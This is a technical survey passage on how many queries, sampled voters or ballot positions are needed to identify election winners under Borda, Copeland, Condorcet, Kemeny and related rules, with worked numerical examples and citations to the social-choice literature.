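Suppose an algorithm has queried every pair except {x, y}, and all 119 answers were exact ties. A population in which every ranking is equally common fits these answers. Swapping x and y on a few ballots that rank x directly above y changes only the contest between them, so y becomes the only Borda winner. Swapping them on a few ballots that rank y directly above x would instead make x the only winner. Both modified populations give the same 119 answers, so whichever candidate the algorithm names is wrong for at least one of them.

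Halpern and colleagues extend this argument to every computable scoring rule. Let t* be the smallest query size with which the rule is computable, which is 2 for Borda. They construct profiles in which all orders look equally common unless a query contains every member of one hidden set of t* candidates. A deterministic algorithm that uses t-queries must therefore cover every set of t* candidates, meaning that each such set has to lie inside at least one query. The smallest number of queries that does this is called a covering number. It is at least

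C(m, t*) / C(t, t*)

because there are C(m, t*) sets to cover and each query covers C(t, t*) of them. Covering them all is also enough, since the answers then determine every score.

Larger queries reduce the number considerably. With 16 candidates and four per query, the formula gives 120/6 = 20, and 20 queries are enough because 20 groups of four can include every pair exactly once. A scoring rule with quadratic points needs sets of three, so it takes 560 queries if each covers only three candidates.

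Choosing queries at random helps little. If an algorithm's queries cover a share q of the sets, its worst-case chance of finding the winner is at most the smaller of q + 1/m and q + (1 − q)/t*. For Borda with 16 candidates, querying 26 pairs gives at most a 28 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance requires querying at least 108 of the 120 pairs.

The true chances can be even lower than these formulas allow. With three candidates, the formulas allow a success rate of 2/3 after one pair query and 5/6 after two. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best possible worst-case rates are 1/3 and 1/2, so a single query cannot guarantee beating a random guess by any fixed amount.

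Two queries are enough to find the winner with probability 1/2. The method picks one of the three candidates at random and queries both of its pairs, which gives its Borda score. If the score is above average, the method names that candidate. Otherwise, it names one of the other two at random. The hard case is when two candidates are above average. The method is then right if it examined the winner, wrong if it examined the other strong candidate, and right half the time if it examined the weak one, so it succeeds with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

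Proving that nothing does better requires populations in which the size of an answer does not help identify the winner. Let p be the share who prefer a to b, q the share who prefer b to c, and r the share who prefer c to a. Relative to the average, the Borda scores of a, b and c are p − r, q − p and r − q. Halpern and colleagues choose shares so that the gaps between adjacent ones are consecutive Fibonacci multiples of a tiny unit. Suppose the two queries show that q is 8 units above p. Then r may be 5 or 13 units below p, or 5 or 13 units above q, and all four are equally likely. Candidate a wins if r is 13 below p, c wins if r is 13 above q, and b wins in the other two cases. The best guess is b, which is right half the time.

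For more than three candidates, the best success rate with a given number of queries is unknown.

### Other rules based on head-to-head results

Dey studies queries that reveal only who wins a contest, not by how much. One application is choosing among drugs, where each comparison may take a clinical trial.

If 15 candidates are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next seven, all of them have seven wins and are Copeland winners. Reversing any one result would leave a candidate with only six wins and change the list of winners, so an algorithm that has to list every winner must query all 105 pairs. Dey proves the same for Slater's rule, which elects the top candidate of the ranking that agrees with the most head-to-head results. Naming just one Copeland winner takes almost as many queries. An algorithm that names v must query at least 98 pairs, because it can skip only v's seven losses.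 Reversing any other result would give another candidate eight wins.

The number of queries also grows like m² for finding the top cycle, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. An algorithm can avoid most of these queries if it is given in advance a small upper bound k on the size of the top cycle. Members can lose only to one another, so each has at most k − 1 losses. Among any 2k candidates, at least one loses to k or more of the others and so cannot be a member. Dey's algorithm removes such candidates from many groups in parallel, which takes on the order of mk log m queries.

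Working with a single group takes slightly fewer queries. The method queries all pairs among 2k candidates, discards one that has k losses, and compares a new candidate with the rest, repeating until every candidate has been in the group. This takes at most (2k − 1)(m − k) queries. With 1,000 candidates and k = 3, that is 4,985 of the 499,500 pairs. With k = 1 it is m − 1, the same as the knockout. If there are no tied contests, the results within the top cycle also determine the winners under Copeland's and Slater's rules.

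### Asking voters for their next favourite

Finding a Condorcet winner takes few pair queries, but some other types of question require more. In Shah and Yu's model, each question asks one voter for their next favourite candidate, and the algorithm can stop only once the answers prove who won. They compare the number of questions the algorithm asks with the fewest that someone who already knew all the ballots would need to prove the result. The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between these two numbers.

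The best possible ratio is 2 for plurality and k for k-approval when k is at least 2. For Borda, it is at least 3 and grows no faster than √m. For every Condorcet-consistent rule, it grows in proportion to m, as does the ratio from asking every voter for a complete ranking.

An example with 101 voters and 100 candidates shows how an algorithm can save questions under Borda. Fifty voters rank a first and b second, fifty rank b first and a second, and the last voter ranks a 99th and b 100th. Asking everyone for their next favourite, round by round, takes 9,999 questions, because a and b stay level until the last voter names a. But after two rounds, only a and b can still win, and 100 voters have already ranked both. An algorithm that stops questioning those voters needs only 299 questions.

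### Replacing exact answers with voters

Suppose now that a pollster can only sample voters, but knows that there is a Condorcet winner w who gets at least 60 per cent against each of 15 rivals. The pollster wants to find w with 95 per cent probability.

If each of s sampled voters gives a full ballot, the pollster can look for the Condorcet winner of the sample. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that w fails to win a given contest in the sample is at most exp(−2s × 0.1²). There are 15 such contests, so we need

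15 exp(−0.02s) ≤ 0.05, or s ≥ ln(300)/0.02 = 285.2

and 286 voters are enough. The other 105 contests do not matter.

Now suppose each voter answers only one comparison. The pollster can run a knockout and ask new voters in every match. Candidate w plays four matches, and mistakes in the others do no harm. With s voters per match, we need

4 exp(−0.02s) ≤ 0.05, or s ≥ ln(80)/0.02 = 219.1

so 220 voters per match are enough. Fifteen matches take 3,300 voters.

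An intermediate design uses the same 286 voters in every match. With 95 per cent probability, w beats all 15 rivals among these voters and therefore wins any knockout.

| Design | Voters | Task for each voter | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ballots | 286 | Rank 16 candidates | About 12,900 |
| Knockout, same voters in every match | 286 | 15 comparisons | 4,290 |
| Knockout, new voters in every match | 3,300 | 1 comparison | 3,300 |

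The first total assumes 45 comparisons per ballot. Sorting 16 candidates takes at least that many in the worst case, because 44 yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish all 16! rankings. Full ballots therefore reduce the number of voters needed by a factor of more than 11, but they require about four times as much work from voters in total.

### When there may be no Condorcet winner

With exact answers, the number of queries rises from 15 to 26 if there may be no Condorcet winner. The increase is larger with sampled voters, because to reject a candidate the pollster has to find a contest that the candidate does not win, and that contest may be an exact tie.

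Suppose the population has either a Condorcet winner with at least 60 per cent in every contest or no Condorcet winner at all. In the second case, every candidate gets 50 per cent or less against somebody. The pollster can declare a winner only if a candidate gets more than 55 per cent against every rival in the sample. This leaves room for an error of only 5 points instead of 10, and there are 16 candidates who might pass by mistake:

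16 exp(−2s × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, or s ≥ 1,154

That is about four times as many full ballots as before. If each voter makes only one comparison, running a knockout tournament and then checking the survivor against all 15 rivals with new voters takes about 23,000 voters, seven times as many as before. No fixed sample size is enough without a guaranteed gap of this kind.

A guaranteed margin of victory also separates the two cases. If there is a Condorcet winner and at least 10 per cent of ballots must change to alter the result, that candidate has about 60 per cent or more in every contest. If there is none, Hillebrand and colleagues show that changing at most

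1 + 3 log₂ m + 3D

ballots makes candidate c the Condorcet winner, where D is the number of votes by which c loses its worst contest. In a large electorate with the same 10 per cent margin, every candidate must therefore lose some contest by at least about 3.3 per cent of the votes, which means getting no more than about 48.3 per cent. Telling 60 per cent from 48.3 takes about 850 full ballots.

### When sampled comparisons need fewer answers

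Finding the Borda winner among many candidates can take fewer sampled voters than exact queries if the winner has a clear lead. Each sampled voter compares a random pair of candidates, and the one they prefer gets a point.

Let β(x) be the probability that x beats a random rival on a random ballot, which is x's average Borda score divided by m − 1. A random pair includes x with probability 2/m, so a voter gives x a point with probability 2β(x)/m. Suppose β(w) is at least ε higher than β(z) for every rival z. If a voter gives a point to w with probability p and to z with probability r, a standard Chernoff argument shows that the chance of z having at least as many points as w after s voters is at most

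exp(−s(√p − √r)²)

Substituting p = 2β(w)/m and r = 2β(z)/m gives

(√p − √r)² = (2/m) × (β(w) − β(z))² / (√β(w) + √β(z))² ≥ ε²/(2m)

since the last denominator is at most 4. Adding up the chances for all m − 1 rivals, we find that

s = (2m/ε²) ln((m − 1)/δ)

voters are enough. This grows like m log m, while the number of pairs grows like m². For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05:

| Candidates | Voters with one comparison each | Exact pair queries with no promised lead |
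|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,564 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 495,125 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 million | 50.0 million |

This advantage comes from the promised lead. With the same lead, an algorithm with exact access would need no more queries than the pollster needs voters, because it could simulate the voters' answers. It has to query every pair only when the lead may be arbitrarily small. With a lead of 0.2, about 645 full ballots would also be enough for 10,000 candidates, but voters would not realistically rank that many.

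### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Computer scientists study adaptive comparisons under the name dueling bandits. An algorithm repeatedly chooses two options, observes which one wins a noisy comparison, and uses the result to choose the next pair. If a new random voter makes each comparison, this is a poll that asks each voter to compare one pair.

To find a Condorcet winner who is known to exist, one can compare that candidate with each rival. If the winner gets a share ½ + Δᵢ against rival i, this takes on the order of

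ln(1/δ) × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + …)

comparisons, a bound that Maiti and colleagues achieved in 2024. It becomes very large if the winner barely beats some rivals. But there is another way to rule out a rival, which is to find somebody else who beats it clearly.

For example, suppose 100 candidates are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts at a random point and ranks them clockwise. Each candidate then gets at most 10 per cent of the vote against any of the ten before it. Suppose there is also a candidate w, whom 50.1 per cent of voters rank first and the rest rank last. Candidate w is the Condorcet winner, but confirming this by comparing w with every other candidate takes about 300 million comparisons by the formula above. Showing that each of the others loses to one of the ten before it takes far fewer.

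In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) calculate how many comparisons this takes. If s of the m candidates beat candidate i by a gap of at least Δ, finding one of them takes about m/s attempts of 1/Δ² comparisons each. Confirming the defeat takes another ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons. In the circle, s is 10 and Δ is 0.4, so finding the defeats takes about 6,300 comparisons and confirming them takes about 1,900. A further term for the hardest candidate adds about 200. All these figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need s or Δ as inputs, and it performs at least as well as the direct method, up to logarithmic factors.

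Saad and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any pairwise gaps without exact ties, they construct a problem with the same winner and equally difficult gaps, but place the informative defeats where the algorithm cannot predict them. Every reliable method then has at least a chance δ of needing about as many comparisons as their upper bound. The average number of comparisons can be lower by a factor as large as the number of candidates, so a pollster with a fixed budget may need many more voters than the average.

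They also tested their algorithm on artificial problems in which most of the weaker candidates tied with one another. With 64 candidates, it used fewer comparisons than the method of Maiti and colleagues. An older method by Karnin was competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of candidates rose to 900.

### Sampling for a Kemeny ranking

Kemeny's rule requires a whole ranking, the one that disagrees least with the voters. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, measure disagreement by adding up, over all pairs, the share of voters who order the pair the other way. To come within ρ of the smallest possible disagreement with probability 1 − δ, they sample each pair

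½ (m(m − 1)/ρ)² ln(m(m − 1)/δ)

times. For four candidates, ρ = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,096 voters per pair, or 6,576 comparisons in total. If each voter gave a full ballot, the same 1,096 or so voters could serve for all six pairs.

Their experiment used this number of comparisons on only ten voters, sampled with replacement. Asking all ten about all six pairs would take 60 comparisons and give the exact shares. When they forbid asking a voter about the same pair twice, their formula gives a sample size of 9.9 of the ten voters per pair.

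A ranking with nearly minimal disagreement may still have the wrong candidate on top. George and Dimitrakakis show that when the contests are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small error in the shares can reverse the entire Kemeny ranking, even when the sample leaves out only one voter. More samples therefore guarantee low disagreement, but they identify the Kemeny winner only if the margin is large enough.

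### Voters who randomise their answers

Voters may not want to reveal their preferences to a pollster. Under local differential privacy, each voter randomizes their answer so that a change in their ranking would alter the probability of any reported answer by at most a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is e, or about 2.7. A voter who compares two candidates can then tell the truth with probability 73.1 per cent and give the opposite answer otherwise. A candidate with 60 per cent support appears to have 54.6 per cent. In the 16-candidate knockout with new voters in every match, each match takes 1,026 voters instead of 220, for a total of 15,390.

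Hillebrand and colleagues ask how large the margin of victory must be when all n voters take part and randomise their answers. Even with two candidates, the noise is on the order of √n votes, so a margin much smaller than that is not enough. The table gives the margins in ballots and omits constant and logarithmic factors. In the table, c is a positive constant.

| Rule | Enough in one round | Unavoidable in one round | Enough in several rounds |
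|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | √n | √n | √n |
| Plurality with runoff | m√n | m√n | √n |
| Condorcet | m√n | m√n | √(mn) |
| Maximin | m√n | m√n | m√n |
| STV | 2^(m/2) √n | smaller of n/m and 2^(c√m) √n | m²√n |

Several rounds help because the pollster can limit questions to the contests that come up. In a single round, voters must answer before anyone knows which pairs will matter, so they spread the information they are allowed to send over all pairs. For 16 candidates and a margin of 10 per cent, finding a Condorcet winner takes on the order of m²/ε² = 25,600 voters in one round and m/ε² = 1,600 in several, leaving out the same factors.

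To prove the one-round lower bounds, Hillebrand and colleagues add made-up ballots to the voters' randomised answers. These ballots turn the election into a race between two chosen candidates, and the result shows whether a pairwise statistic is above some threshold. The voters' answers are already fixed, so they can be reused for every pair and threshold. A method that worked with smaller margins would therefore reveal all the pairwise statistics more accurately than local privacy allows. Except for plurality, these lower bounds apply only to methods with a very small chance of error, at most on the order of 1/(m²n²) for Condorcet, maximin and runoff.

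For several rounds, the only proven lower bound for every rule in the table is √n, so it is not known whether Condorcet winners require the extra factor of √m. For STV, the bound for several rounds is lower than the one-round bound only above 16 candidates, where 2^(m/2) exceeds m². With 40 candidates, it is more than 600 times lower.

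## What a known or assumed distribution of rankings adds

If each of 1,001 voters tosses a fair coin to choose between two candidates, a pollster who knows this can still only guess who won, because the result depends on how the coins landed. But with more candidates, knowing the distribution that rankings are drawn from can greatly reduce how much a pollster has to ask voters, compared with the bounds for full ballots that assume nothing about the distribution. How much it helps depends on the voting rule and on whether the assumed distribution is correct.

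### Seeing only the top of each ballot

The pollster in Filmus and Oren's model knows the distribution of rankings but sees only the top k places on each ballot. The pollster aims to name the winner of a very large electorate with probability approaching 1 as the number of candidates, m, grows.

If all rankings are equally likely, only chance separates the candidates, and a larger electorate does not help. Chance differences between scores grow like √n both in the places the pollster sees and in the places below them, so the hidden places matter as much in a large electorate as in a small one.

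A natural method gives each reported candidate the usual points and each unreported candidate the average of the remaining points. Under Borda with ten candidates and k = 3, the reported candidates get 9, 8 and 7 points and the others get 3 each. The method fails if the hidden places overturn the lead in the visible scores. That lead is usually small, because the visible scores of the m candidates behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution, and the two largest draws are typically about 1/√(log m) standard deviations apart. Filmus and Oren prove that no method works if the ratio of visible to hidden variance grows more slowly than log m, and that this one works if the ratio grows faster than (log m)^(4/3).

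The points for each place determine how quickly the hidden variance shrinks. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. A geometric rule makes each place worth a fixed fraction of the one above, here one half. With 20 candidates and equally likely rankings, the formulas give these hidden shares of the variance in a candidate's score:

| Top places reported | Borda | Harmonic | Geometric |
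|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 61% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |

Under the harmonic rule, the hidden share falls roughly like 1/k, so the pollster needs at least about log m places, and slightly more than (log m)^(4/3) are enough. Under a geometric rule, it falls exponentially, so about log log m places are enough. Borda in practice requires a constant share of all m places. Strictly, the criterion implies that no fixed share below 100 per cent is enough as m grows, but the top 90 per cent of places leave only a thousandth of the variance hidden, which would not matter until log m approached 1,000.

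Filmus and Oren prove a lower bound for Copeland that is smaller than m by only a logarithmic factor, and they suspect that the true number is proportional to m. In their simulations with 20 candidates and 2,000 voters, filling in averages worked about as well as the best possible prediction for the three scoring rules, but clearly worse for Copeland.

### Easier and harder distributions

If the known distribution favours one candidate, the pollster may not need any ballots. Suppose that, for every t below m, candidate w is more likely than any other candidate to be in a voter's top t places. Then, under every positional scoring rule, w has the highest expected score and almost certainly wins if the electorate is large.

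The hard distributions have two equally strong favourites whose order depends on places far down the ballot. One example has 1,000 candidates under the harmonic rule. Half the voters put candidates x and y in places 50 and 51, and the other half put them in places 500 and 1,000, in random order each time. The other candidates fill the remaining places at random. Candidates x and y each average about 0.0107 points per voter and the others about 0.0075, so x or y wins.

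The order of x and y makes a difference of 0.0004 points on a ballot of the first kind and 0.001 on a ballot of the second. A pollster who sees the top 499 places sees only the 0.0004-point differences and names the right winner about 62 per cent of the time. A pollster who sees one more place learns who is 500th on the second kind of ballot, which settles the election. Filmus and Oren use a construction of this type to prove that the harmonic rule can require a number of places proportional to m, even though log m places or slightly more are enough when all rankings are equally likely.

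Under a geometric rule, on the order of log m places are enough for any known distribution, because the winner's average score is at least about 1/m and places far enough down are worth much less than that. For example, if each place is worth half the one above, place 31 is worth less than a billionth of first place.

### Choosing the length of the ballot

A pollster who has profiles from similar electorates can choose k without knowing the distribution. *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, by Lu and Boutilier, describes a method for polls in which each voter answers only once. A candidate's maximum regret is the largest number of points by which it could trail the winner, given what voters have reported. The pollster picks the candidate with the smallest maximum regret, and that candidate certainly wins if its maximum regret is zero.

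In the 100-voter example, suppose the pollster knows only the first choices, which are 40 for a, 35 for c and 25 for b. Under Borda, a would trail c by 55 points if a's supporters all put c second and everyone else put a last. This is a's maximum regret, compared with 70 for c and 90 for b, so the pollster picks a. On the full ballots, b wins and a is 45 points behind.

To choose k, Lu and Boutilier cut the ballots in each sampled profile to every possible length and count how often the smallest maximum regret is within a chosen tolerance. They take the shortest length that succeeds often enough, with an allowance ξ for sampling error. With

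(1/(2ξ²)) ln(2(m − 2)/η)

profiles, two things hold with probability at least 1 − η. The chosen length is no longer than the shortest one that truly meets the target, and its true success rate is less than 2ξ below the target.

Each sample here is a profile, meaning the rankings of a whole electorate. With ten candidates and 95 per cent confidence, 100 profiles allow ξ = 0.17, so a target of 90 per cent guarantees only 56 per cent. Raising the guarantee to 88 per cent takes 28,842 profiles, and hardly any pollster has records of that many similar elections. Simulated profiles are easy to generate, but the guarantee then applies to the model that produced them.

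Lu and Boutilier tested Borda with ten candidates and 100 voters, mostly using the Mallows model, in which a parameter φ runs from 0 (all voters agree) to 1 (all rankings are equally likely). Regret per voter ranges from 0 to 9 points. At φ = 0.6, knowing each voter's top four choices kept maximum regret to 0.6 points or less in 90 of 100 profiles. Reducing it to zero required about six choices per voter, but the candidate picked from first choices alone was nearly always the true winner.

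At φ = 1, a reasonable guarantee required five to seven places. The candidate picked after two places was less than half a point per voter behind the winner in 97 of 100 profiles, but even a candidate picked at random would be only about 0.47 points behind on average.

Another test used 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, divided into groups of 100. Knowing each voter's top five choices was usually enough to identify the winner with certainty. In a test on ballots from the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates, knowing the top seven kept maximum regret to about half a point per voter. But the Dublin test used only the 3,662 complete ballots out of 43,942, and voters who rank every candidate may differ from those who stop early.

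### Noisy copies of one true order

The Mallows model goes back to Condorcet's idea that voters are imperfect judges of a true order. If a voter's chance p of getting each pair of candidates right is above ½, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairs that the ranking orders differently from the true order. Micha and Shah's simulations use p = ¾.

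Let the true order be a, b, c and let p be two thirds, so that φ is ½. Each additional wrong pair makes a ranking half as likely:

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Expected voters out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 8 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 |

Candidate a has 12 first places, b has 6 and c has 3. Of the 21 voters, 14 prefer a to b, 14 prefer b to c, and 16 prefer a to c.

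*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) studies how many votes a rule needs to recover the full true order. Kemeny, Copeland, Schulze and several other rules return an order whenever a majority supports it on every pair. In this example, the true order has at least two-thirds support on each pair, whatever the number of candidates m, so by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, a sample size that grows only like log m is enough.

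Every rule needs at least a constant times log m votes to recover the true order. Swapping two neighbours in that order changes the probability of any single ballot by at most a factor of 1/φ, and a small sample cannot rule out all m − 1 such swaps. Kemeny's rule needs the fewest votes of any rule.

Plurality does far worse, because each candidate's share of first places is only φ times that of the candidate above it in the true order. With 20 candidates and φ = ½, only about three voters in a million put either of the last two first. Until one of them turns up in the sample, plurality has no information about the order of that pair. For φ = ½ and 95 per cent confidence, the arguments in the paper give these numbers of votes:

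| Candidates | Any rule needs at least | Enough for Kemeny or Copeland | Plurality needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 123 | 154 |
| 20 | 9 | 149 | 157,287 |
| 30 | 10 | 164 | 161 million |

For Borda, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that on the order of m² log m votes are enough. Their proof allows for a single ballot moving a candidate by up to m places. When φ is fixed, candidates rarely land far from their true positions, so the number of votes needed is probably much smaller.

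Plurality has trouble ordering the candidates at the bottom, but not finding the one at the top. When φ is ½, the top candidate gets about half of all first places and the runner-up about a quarter. By the Chernoff bound used earlier for random pairs, 70 ballots are then enough for plurality to find the top candidate with 95 per cent probability, however many candidates there are.

In a large electorate drawn from a Mallows model, the candidate at the top of the true order wins under plurality, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule. Pairwise comparisons are therefore enough to identify the plurality winner, which they cannot do in general. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) shows that in a version of the model where each voter ranks only some of the candidates, the true order can still be recovered if every pair appears together on enough ballots.

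### When some ballots are corrupt

Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume that honest ballots come from a Mallows model and that an adversary sees all the ballots, then replaces up to a share ε of them. (Here ε is not the margin of victory.) They measure the error in an estimated order by squaring the number of places each candidate is off, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

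If voters are fairly accurate, a little corruption does no harm, because replacing 1 per cent of ballots cannot reverse a two-thirds majority. The problem is difficult when φ is close to 1, because every majority is then narrow. For any φ and any ε below 0.1, Liu and Moitra's algorithm recovers the order from about (m/ε)² full ballots, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its error is at most of order ε log(1/ε)/(1 − φ), which does not grow with the number of candidates.

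Liu and Moitra prove that this is impossible if each voter reports on only a constant number K of candidates. They compare two true orders, 1, 2, 3, 4, … and 2, 1, 4, 3, …, with φ = 1 − ε/(2K). For K = 2 and 1 per cent corruption (ε = 0.01), φ is 0.9975. A voter then ranks candidate 1 above candidate 2 with probability 50.06 per cent if the first order is true and 49.94 per cent if the second is. An adversary who reverses about one answer in 800 can make the answers about this pair fit the wrong order.

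The same holds for any K candidates, because their rankings under the two possible true orders differ on less than a fraction ε of ballots, so no method can determine which order is true. The two orders are √m apart, so the estimate is off by at least √m/2 in one of the two cases.

Full ballots combine the weak evidence from all the pairs. With 10,000 candidates there are 5,000 swapped pairs, and an honest voter orders each pair independently of the others. About 53 per cent of honest voters agree with the true order on more than half of these pairs and about 46 per cent on fewer than half, a difference that replacing 1 per cent of the ballots cannot hide.

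This advantage does not carry over to finding a single winner. Suppose the pollster knows the rest of the order and needs to learn only whether candidate 1 or candidate 2 is first. The adversary can hide the answer by swapping these two on about one ballot in 800. Full ballots do not help, because the other positions give no further information about which of the two is first.

### When voters really disagree

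The Mallows model treats disagreement as error. If voters want different things, there may be no true order to recover. For example, if the 21 voters in the table above are joined by 21 more whose rankings are distributed the same way around the opposite order c, b, a, then nine voters rank a, b, c, nine rank c, b, a, and each of the other four rankings has six voters.

Every head-to-head contest is now a 21–21 tie. Under plurality, a and c tie with 15 first places each, ahead of b with 12. But b wins under veto, because only 12 voters rank b last, compared with 15 for each of the others. The voting rule matters again, and so does the question voters are asked, because pairwise comparisons give the same results here as in a population where all rankings are equally common.

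*Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues, 2014) uses two opposite camps of this kind to show that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the camps at any sample size. It also gives an algorithm that learns two camps from enough full ballots, even when their central orders are close. The algorithm finds each camp's leading candidates using only voters' top three choices. The two orders, the sizes of the camps and their values of φ determine the whole profile, and so the winner under any voting rule.

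The central orders are harder to learn when there are more camps. In *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020), Mao and Wu find these orders using several pairwise comparisons from each voter, and the number of voters they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But Liu and Moitra's earlier *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) considers algorithms that are given only rough estimates of how often voters put a few named candidates in particular places. With k camps and m candidates, the resources such an algorithm needs can grow at least as fast as m to the power log₂ k.

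A large sample can show that a single Mallows model does not fit. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with 11 votes:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

A majority of voters prefers a to b, a to c, and b to c. But b leads a by 5 to 4 in first places and by 9 to 8 in top-two places, so every positional scoring rule puts b ahead of a. Under a Mallows model, positional scoring rules and rules that follow pairwise majorities both recover the true order as votes accumulate, so a million voters with these shares would practically rule the model out. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that both also do so under any other model with one true order in which a ranking becomes less likely with each additional pair it puts in the wrong order, so these votes would practically rule out those models too.

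Researchers disagree about how well the model describes real votes. Caragiannis and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a good fit, and cite an experiment in which voters' errors were far from the model's predictions. However, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) describes real elections as typically close to some election that the model generates. In its simulations with ten candidates and 100 voters, when there was one central order, Copeland and Borda produced the most robust winners at every noise level. The results were mixed when some voters followed the reverse order.

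The Mallows model also produces only full rankings. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *An autocomplete model for elections*, report that only about 11.6 per cent of the ballots in the Scottish local elections they studied were complete. Their model records how often each candidate comes directly after each other candidate, and how often a ballot starts or ends with each one, then uses these frequencies to generate ballots one name at a time. It does not assume a true order.

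Duchin and Tapp trained the model only on partial ballots and used it to complete them. It did better than similar models based on places or head-to-head results, and was the only one to beat filling in the missing places at random. A pollster could use such a model to apply Borda to partial ballots. The winner would then depend partly on the assumption that voters who stopped early would have continued like those who ranked more candidates.

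## How many voters suffice for a nearly best winner

Finding the majority winner between two candidates takes about 270 sampled voters if the winner has 55 per cent of the vote, but about 680,000 if the winner has 50.1 per cent. Pollsters rarely know the margin in advance. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, avoid this problem by seeking a candidate who is nearly as good for the voters as rankings allow, even if a complete count would produce a different winner. The number of sampled voters this takes does not depend on the margin of victory.

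### Cost as distance

The model treats every voter and candidate as a point, which may be a place on a map or a position on political issues. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The best candidate is the one with the smallest average distance from the voters.

A voting rule uses only the rankings, and many sets of distances fit the same rankings. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest ratio between its winner's total distance from the voters and the best candidate's, over all profiles and all distances that fit them.

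Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, gives an example with two candidates and two voters. Suppose a town has to choose between two library sites, a and b, which are 4 km apart. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b. Both of these situations fit the rankings, since a voter who lives halfway may put either site first:

| Where the voters live | Average distance to a | Average distance to b |
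|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 at a, voter 2 halfway | 1 km | 3 km |
| Voter 1 halfway, voter 2 at b | 3 km | 1 km |

Whichever site a rule picks may be three times as far away as the other, so no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin gives an expected distance of 2 km, twice that of the better site.

A similar calculation works for any division of the vote. Suppose a share p of voters prefers a to b, and let D be the distance between the two. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from b, so b's cost is at least pD/2. Only the other voters can be closer to b than to a, by at most D each, so a's cost exceeds b's by at most (1 − p)D. The cost of a is therefore at most

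1 + (1 − p)D / (pD/2) = 2/p − 1

times the cost of b.

This is why the pollster does not need a promised margin. The bound changes gradually around 50 per cent support, even though the winner changes abruptly there. If a has 50.1 per cent, a's cost is at most 2.99 times b's, and b's is at most 3.01 times a's, so a pollster who picks b by mistake has almost the same guarantee. With 600 sampled voters, the candidate who leads in the sample has at least 45 per cent support in the population with 95 per cent probability. That candidate's cost is then at most 3.44 times the other's, even if a single vote decides the election.

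In the 100-voter example with candidates a, b and c, a wins the plurality vote, but only 40 per cent of voters prefer a to b, so a's cost can be four times b's. Sixty per cent prefer b to a and 65 per cent prefer b to c, so b's cost is at most 2.33 times that of the best candidate.

### Pairing voters with other voters' favourites

By the same formula, a Condorcet winner never costs more than three times as much as the best candidate. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that some candidate meets this bound even when there is no Condorcet winner. They look for a candidate w for whom we can pair each voter i with a voter j, using everyone exactly once on each side, so that i likes w at least as much as j's favourite. If o is the best candidate and d is distance, then

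d(i, w) ≤ d(i, j's favourite) ≤ d(i, o) + d(o, j) + d(j, j's favourite) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(j, o)

Averaging over all the pairs shows that w's average distance from the voters is at most three times o's. If we can pair only a share φ of the voters, a similar calculation gives a ratio of at most 4/φ − 1. In the 100-voter example, we can pair all the voters for b, 95 per cent for c and 80 per cent for a, so the bounds are 3, 3.21 and 4.

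Anagnostides and colleagues apply this rule to a random sample of full ballots. For each candidate, they compute the largest share of sampled voters that they can pair, then choose the candidate with the largest share. They then bound how much sampling can change these shares. They start with a best pairing for one candidate in the whole population and sort the voters into m groups by whose supporters they are paired with, plus one group for unpaired voters. If the sample contained each group, and each candidate's supporters, in the same proportions as the population, the largest share would also be the same. In a real sample, the proportion of every group is slightly off, and these errors add up. Keeping their total below a fixed multiple of ε takes on the order of m/ε² voters when the chance of error is fixed. The chosen candidate then has a share close to 1, so the distortion is at most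 3 + ε.

Copeland's rule needs only accurate pairwise shares, so a sample of order log(m)/ε² is enough, but the rule guarantees only a distortion of 5 + ε. Anagnostides and colleagues left open how the sample for 3 + ε must grow with m. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) states that about ln(m/ε)/ε² voters are enough. Its guarantees concern the expected cost over random panels, while those of Anagnostides and colleagues hold with high probability.

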